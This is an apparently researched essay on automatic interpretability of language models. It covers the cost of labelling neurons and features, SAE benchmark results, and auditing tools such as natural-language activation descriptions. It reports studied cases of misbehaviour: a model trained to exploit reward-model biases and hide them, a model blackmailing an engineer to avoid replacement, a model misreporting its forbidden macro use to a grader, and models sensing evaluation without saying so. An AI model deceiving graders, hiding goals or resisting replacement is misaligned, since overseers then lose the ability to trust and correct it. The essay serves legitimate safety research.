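Five excerpts per feature are too few for a reliable score. Paulo and colleagues used 200. At these prices, one detection test with GPT-4o mini on that many excerpts would cost $5,000 per million features, about 31 times the cost of writing the labels. Simulation on the same number of excerpts would cost $188,000. A price of $200 per million labels does not include testing them.

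The cost also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 21 times as much as GPT-4o mini for writing labels, and in Paulo and colleagues' comparison its labels scored about the same as those of Llama 3.1 70B. A small model trained for the job can be cheaper still. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator that, unlike OpenAI's, reads only the label and the plain text. It could score one label for every pole in Llama in 116 GPU-hours, or about $200 at the rate they paid.

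Training the explainer helped too. The tuned GPT-4o mini needed 50 drafts to reach a score that would have taken the ordinary version about 150. An explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o mini, so a model can explain another of its own size. The human expert in the same study spent 3.6 minutes on each pole. At that speed, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to label all of Llama's poles.

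Labelling rare features also requires processing more text to find examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the features in its larger dictionaries never fired. Another 15% fired 200 times or fewer. Using text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the share that never fired to 1%. For a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, the label itself would still cost a fiftieth of a cent, but collecting 40 excerpts would take about 40 billion tokens, or 4,000 times their sample.

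### An estimate for larger models

The number of neurons doesn't always grow as fast as the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has over five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only 1.5 times as many neurons, because each neuron has more weights. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, has about 1.33 million neurons.

The largest open models are much bigger. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* covers the engineering needed to run interpretability methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. In a model with gated neurons, each neuron has three weight vectors, each the same length as the token's vector. If that length is 7,000, a neuron uses 21,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has at most about 48 million neurons.

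No price for labels tested by agents appears to be public. Agents use far more tokens than an explainer that reads a list of excerpts once. *NeuronScope*, for example, uses separate agents to draft a description, break it into parts, group the parts into meanings and revise them after checking the neuron's activations. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per pole and reads 10,000 tokens at each step. EleutherAI's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet works out at about $3.40 per million tokens, so the 100,000 tokens for each pole would cost about 34 cents.

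| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 442,368 | 1.33 million | Up to 48 million |
| One untested label per pole | $180 | $530 | $19,000 |
| Transluce's method | $20,000 | $61,000 | $2.2 million |
| Transluce's method plus an agent's test | $320,000 | $970,000 | $35 million |

Under this assumption, testing by agents makes the project about 16 times as expensive. Even $35 million seems affordable for a company that trains models of this size, but it is too much for most academic groups and non-profits.

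AI prices have fallen a lot since 2024. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. A thirtyfold drop would reduce the agents' share of the largest estimate from about $33 million to $1.1 million. The saving could be smaller, since researchers may spend it on more capable agents or longer experiments.

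The estimates leave out the cost of running the subject model, which could be substantial for a mixture-of-experts model. If an expert receives 2% of the tokens, researchers need to run 50 times as much text through the model for its neurons to process as many tokens as neurons that are always in use. Agents also have to run the subject model during their experiments.

Judged on cost and not on the accuracy of the labels, OpenAI's claim that AI could label every unit has held up well, and the claim that the method would keep up with larger models looks plausible.

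### Samples, complete sets and whole models

A sample is enough to estimate how many units have good labels. About 1,070 randomly chosen poles would give a percentage accurate to within 3 points, 95% of the time, whether the model has a million poles or 96 million. Running the agents on that sample would cost about $360, at 34 cents per pole. Cammarata could estimate the percentage of poles with good labels in Qwen3-32B without labelling the whole model.

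A random sample is almost useless for finding a rare problem. If 100 of 96 million poles were involved in deception, a random sample of 1,070 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. This is the argument for labelling every unit, but it holds only if the labels are good enough to make those 100 poles stand out.

A complete set of labels would still not explain the model. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions don't show how a model makes its decisions or how later representations arise from earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and the earlier neuron in each pair can affect the later one through the residual stream. Most of these effects are probably negligible, but researchers have to find the ones that matter. At EleutherAI's price of $200 per million descriptions, describing every pair would cost about $20 million,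 while describing the positive and negative poles of every neuron once would cost $180. Attention heads would also need explanations.

Transluce found that a list of individual neuron descriptions was too long to be useful, so it built an AI system to group the neurons relevant to a user's question. The system sometimes failed to find informative groups.

### What is known about closed models

The public record on closed models is mostly the 2024 dictionaries. Anthropic and OpenAI extracted millions of features from models they were selling at the time, and Anthropic labelled at least a sample. No company appears to have published the number of labelled units, the share of the network they cover, or the cost of labelling them for any of its current frontier models.

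Recent work on neurons doesn't fill this gap. Shone and Dunlap used open-weight models even though they worked at Anthropic, and Goodfire used open-weight models too. testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with secret architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. The companies that build these models have the weights and could run a project like Transluce's on them. They may already have done so privately, or decided that a complete set of labels isn't worth the money, as Leike said of GPT-4 in 2023.

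## Whether automatic labels have helped safety work

A company that can afford to label every unit can also find out or change what a model is doing by prompting it, fine-tuning it, or training a small classifier on its activations. Labels are worth paying for only if they help with something these methods do badly. Most direct comparisons have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the simpler methods have usually performed better.

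### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B: detecting a concept in text, and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about the concept. The concepts came from samples of 500 automatic labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contain each concept, along with difficult counterexamples that use a related word in another sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a counterexample might mention a savings bank.

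In the detection test, each method gives every text a score. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary requests while the researchers add a multiple of some direction to its activations. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the request (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

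S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
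| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA trains a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. These methods need training examples, but the 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent to generate.

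The last two rows help distinguish failures of the labels from failures of the dictionary. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but often a different feature had that label. Part of the gain may come from quirks of machine-written text, since just counting words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues also attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract concepts.

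Better selection did not improve steering. A feature that detects a concept may do little to produce it, and it can be hard to tell from descriptions which features can produce it. Anthropic researchers collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all looked potentially related to blue.

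Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. When they selected features using only the parts of the procedure concerned with interpretability, the features also had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. This is good evidence that poor selection and labelling had limited SAEs' performance. But LoRA scored only about two-thirds as high as prompting, and the procedure needs supervision, which automatic labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

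### Detecting harmful requests

Safety teams often already know what they want to detect. The standard tool for detecting it is a linear probe, a classifier that computes w · x + b from the model's activations x, using weights w learned from labelled examples. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on a few features might ignore irrelevant details and work better on new kinds of text.

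In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary probes on a large collection of classification tasks. The SAE probes did worse on average but better on some individual datasets, so the researchers tried combining the two kinds. These combinations didn't consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage at first, which disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

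In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. In an earlier update, the team had said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study them further.

They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat that text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to detect dangerous words would fail on these harmless requests.

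Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

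None of these probes used the labels, so the results are evidence against the dictionary's features as units, not against their descriptions. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe was combining many concepts and the SAE was working as intended. Either way, an auditor looking for a single feature labelled "harmful intent" would not have found a reliable detector.

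The team gave SAE research a lower priority after this, based on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering, and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and most of the clear successes involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find practical tasks where they outperform other methods. They did not call SAEs useless, and they thought future versions might fix some of the flaws.

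They also found a problem with how researchers usually report label quality, which is to average the scores of randomly chosen features. This gives a feature that fires constantly the same weight as a rare one, so a set of labels can score well on average and still describe much of the model's activity badly. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and has a label that scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it fires gives 0.57.

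*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's further shift, by December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making AI go well.

### Labels as a source of ideas

The strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that they help with discovery. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can use a probe or a steering method, whereas a dictionary of labelled features can reveal something they hadn't thought to look for. It can be useful for this even if it is no better than a probe at detection.

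In the DeepMind experiment, SAE features helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless training requests, which came from different datasets, also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison, which also made the ordinary probes look better than they might have without an SAE. However, the team thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods were about as good at revealing such flaws.

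Auditing games are a better test, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model. For the best-known one, Anthropic researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective in 2025. This account comes from a later Anthropic paper that reused the model, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

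The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to visit a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the root cause, which is that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them, rather than just spot individual biases.

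The first AI agents to play this game succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one that had not been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have been a complicated way to search the training data.

They repeated the game with a new agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on generic text. Adding the SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The agent could find individual symptoms because the SAE had features for things like chocolate in recipes, but the SAE had no feature for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately.

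In this game, labelled features added little beyond what auditors learned from conversation and search. The SAE failed largely because it had no separate feature for the behaviour, so a more accurate label for the chocolate feature would not have helped. A dictionary might do better on a behaviour based on a common concept, but an auditor can't assume that it will have a feature for a new kind of misalignment.

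### Using neurons in audits

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study on neurons is more encouraging. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, its automatic description, and the J-lens, which estimates the tokens the neuron promotes. Neither method required training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples.

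Shone and Dunlap report that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on examples. That agrees with the results for SAEs. A safety team with a good set of examples would probably still train a classifier, but a team with only a description of the problem might start with neurons.

Unlike the features in AxBench, the neurons' output directions steered the models about as well as trained methods did. One likely reason is that Shone and Dunlap considered what a neuron adds to the output, while the AxBench labels mostly describe what activates a feature. The two studies also used different tasks. Because Shone and Dunlap's selection combined all three kinds of evidence, their result doesn't show how much the automatic descriptions contributed.

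The J-lens may also improve. It averages over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate estimate for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, and researchers can use it in place of the original.

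For auditing, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt changes what the model does
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely
- subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them

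The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning also mostly put existing neurons to new use. If a neuron keeps its function, its label from the original model may still be useful after fine-tuning, and auditors could concentrate on the neurons that changed.

The most practically important finding concerned unlearning, which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, from a model before releasing it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models seemed to have learned something like a backdoor that suppresses the correct answers. Studying the neurons helped them see how this works, which they could not have learned from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

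This comes fairly close to OpenAI's hope that interpretability would find safety problems. Nobody had planted the flaw for the auditors to find, and a developer who relied on the test score would have overestimated how safe the model was. But the auditors used differences between two versions of a model as well as the neurons' functions, and they might not have needed a complete set of labels.

### Agents and circuits

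OpenAI wanted models to form and test hypotheses as well as read lists of excerpts. MAIA, the 2024 system that designs experiments on neurons in image models, was an early step toward this. Goodfire's agents do similar work on language models. Both still describe individual units, but they do much more active testing than GPT-4 did in 2023.

*NeuronScope* explains each of a neuron's meanings separately. However, it uses only text that strongly activates the neuron, so it misses any meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

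Circuits are a harder test of the forecast because they require an explanation of how units work together. Researchers can study them with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A program can calculate the connections, but someone still has to interpret the features and the graph. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that this took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, and suggested that AI might help with longer ones.

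If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and the work grows in proportion to length, a 3,000-word transcript would take 300 hours. It could easily take longer, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of words. Arora and colleagues' method for selecting neurons speeds up finding a circuit but not interpreting it.

Accurate labels should help most at this stage, since a graph of unlabelled features is hard for a person or an agent to read. Auditing agents already combine such tools with conversations and searches, revising their hypotheses as they go. They now do part of the researcher's job without first explaining the entire network.

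### Describing a whole activation in words

The method that differs most from OpenAI's describes everything a model represents at a given moment, without first dividing it into neurons or features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and tries to reconstruct it, but the compressed form is a short text. Co-authors Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu had also worked on OpenAI's 2023 neuron paper.

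The system has two parts. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h from the subject model and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to reproduce h from z alone. Both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore start by cutting off passages of ordinary text at random points, recording the activation on the last token of each, and having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary.

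The next stage has no correct descriptions to copy. The verbalizer writes a description, the reconstructor turns it into a vector ĥ, and the loss is the squared distance between the two vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this distance directly. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with −L as the reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of the same activation, with losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The first description's loss is below the average of 0.15, so training makes similar descriptions more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable language.

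The overall measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average L) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

If the average loss is 0.15 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. After the initial training on summaries, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions still left out 20% to 40% of the variance.

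This resembles the test that Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a model would run on activations predicted from labels. Here, too, leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse. But the reward doesn't require the text to be true. The two parts could in theory develop a private code, as OpenAI worried in 2023 that GPT-4 might. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

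### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

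Researchers can check claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't directly check claims about what the model believes, which matter most to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. On one classification task with known answers, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 was right 86% of the time, up from 83% before reinforcement learning. An ordinary language model with access to the full text would probably do well on such tests, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of the system.

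Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet in which it planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The description had captured something that influenced the output, because the model switched to endings such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of those completions were odd.

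The best error rate available for a safety question comes from tests of whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. A model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched people's on 97% of 186 descriptions.

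As a control, the researchers used 50 transcripts of people using Claude for coding inside Anthropic. The method flagged two of these (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate also fell, or at least didn't rise, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. These results suggest that the descriptions contain information about the model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

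It is less certain that the false-alarm rate is below the 5% threshold, because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. A 4% rate would also cause problems for routine monitoring, because if a behaviour occurs in 1 transcript in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 40 false alarms for every real case.

Sampling also causes misses. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and the descriptions showed less awareness than the model stated openly. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant part of a response several thousand tokens long. Describing every token would help, but at up to 500 tokens per description, a 5,000-token response could require 2.5 million tokens of descriptions.

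### What the descriptions contributed to audits

In the auditing game, agents with the verbalizer found the root cause without access to the training data, which agents with the SAE had not done reliably. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to known biases of reward models. The verbalizer also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases, so it mainly helped by explaining the symptoms.

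This result calls for some caution. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the fictitious study, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory instead of the activation. This hardly matters for an audit if the model really has the knowledge, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the model was thinking at a particular moment. The choice of layer also mattered, since a verbalizer for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but helped tools of this kind.

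Anthropic has used the method on real models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often before any obvious clue appeared in the prompt. This led researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is one of the clearest cases of automatic descriptions leading researchers to a previously unknown cause of a frontier model's behaviour.

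In another case, labelled features let researchers check a hypothesis about a small circuit, though the hypothesis came from the descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to report the result of a calculation from a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph then showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

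Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, includes a more worrying example in which the model used macros in a task that prohibited them, then added a variable stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although nothing in its written output did.

In these cases the descriptions helped with diagnosis, and other evidence supported the conclusions. It isn't clear that any decision to release, delay or restrict a model has depended on them, or on labels for neurons or features. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites more recent findings from Anthropic and OpenAI about written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor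 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it more important to read activations directly, but neither shows that labels have helped.

In the update published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mentions investigations into recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, where it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

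Activation descriptions therefore fulfil part of OpenAI's broader ambition, but by a different method from the one it proposed. AI systems describe the internals of large commercial models in words, and these descriptions have helped to find real problems. However, they do not label every unit or explain which units produced the activation and how. A researcher who wants to know that still needs circuits, and probably labels for the units in them.

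They also renew the concern about whether the AI assistant is trustworthy, which is now stronger than in 2023 because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, since its reward depends on describing the activation fully. They found some support for this when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.
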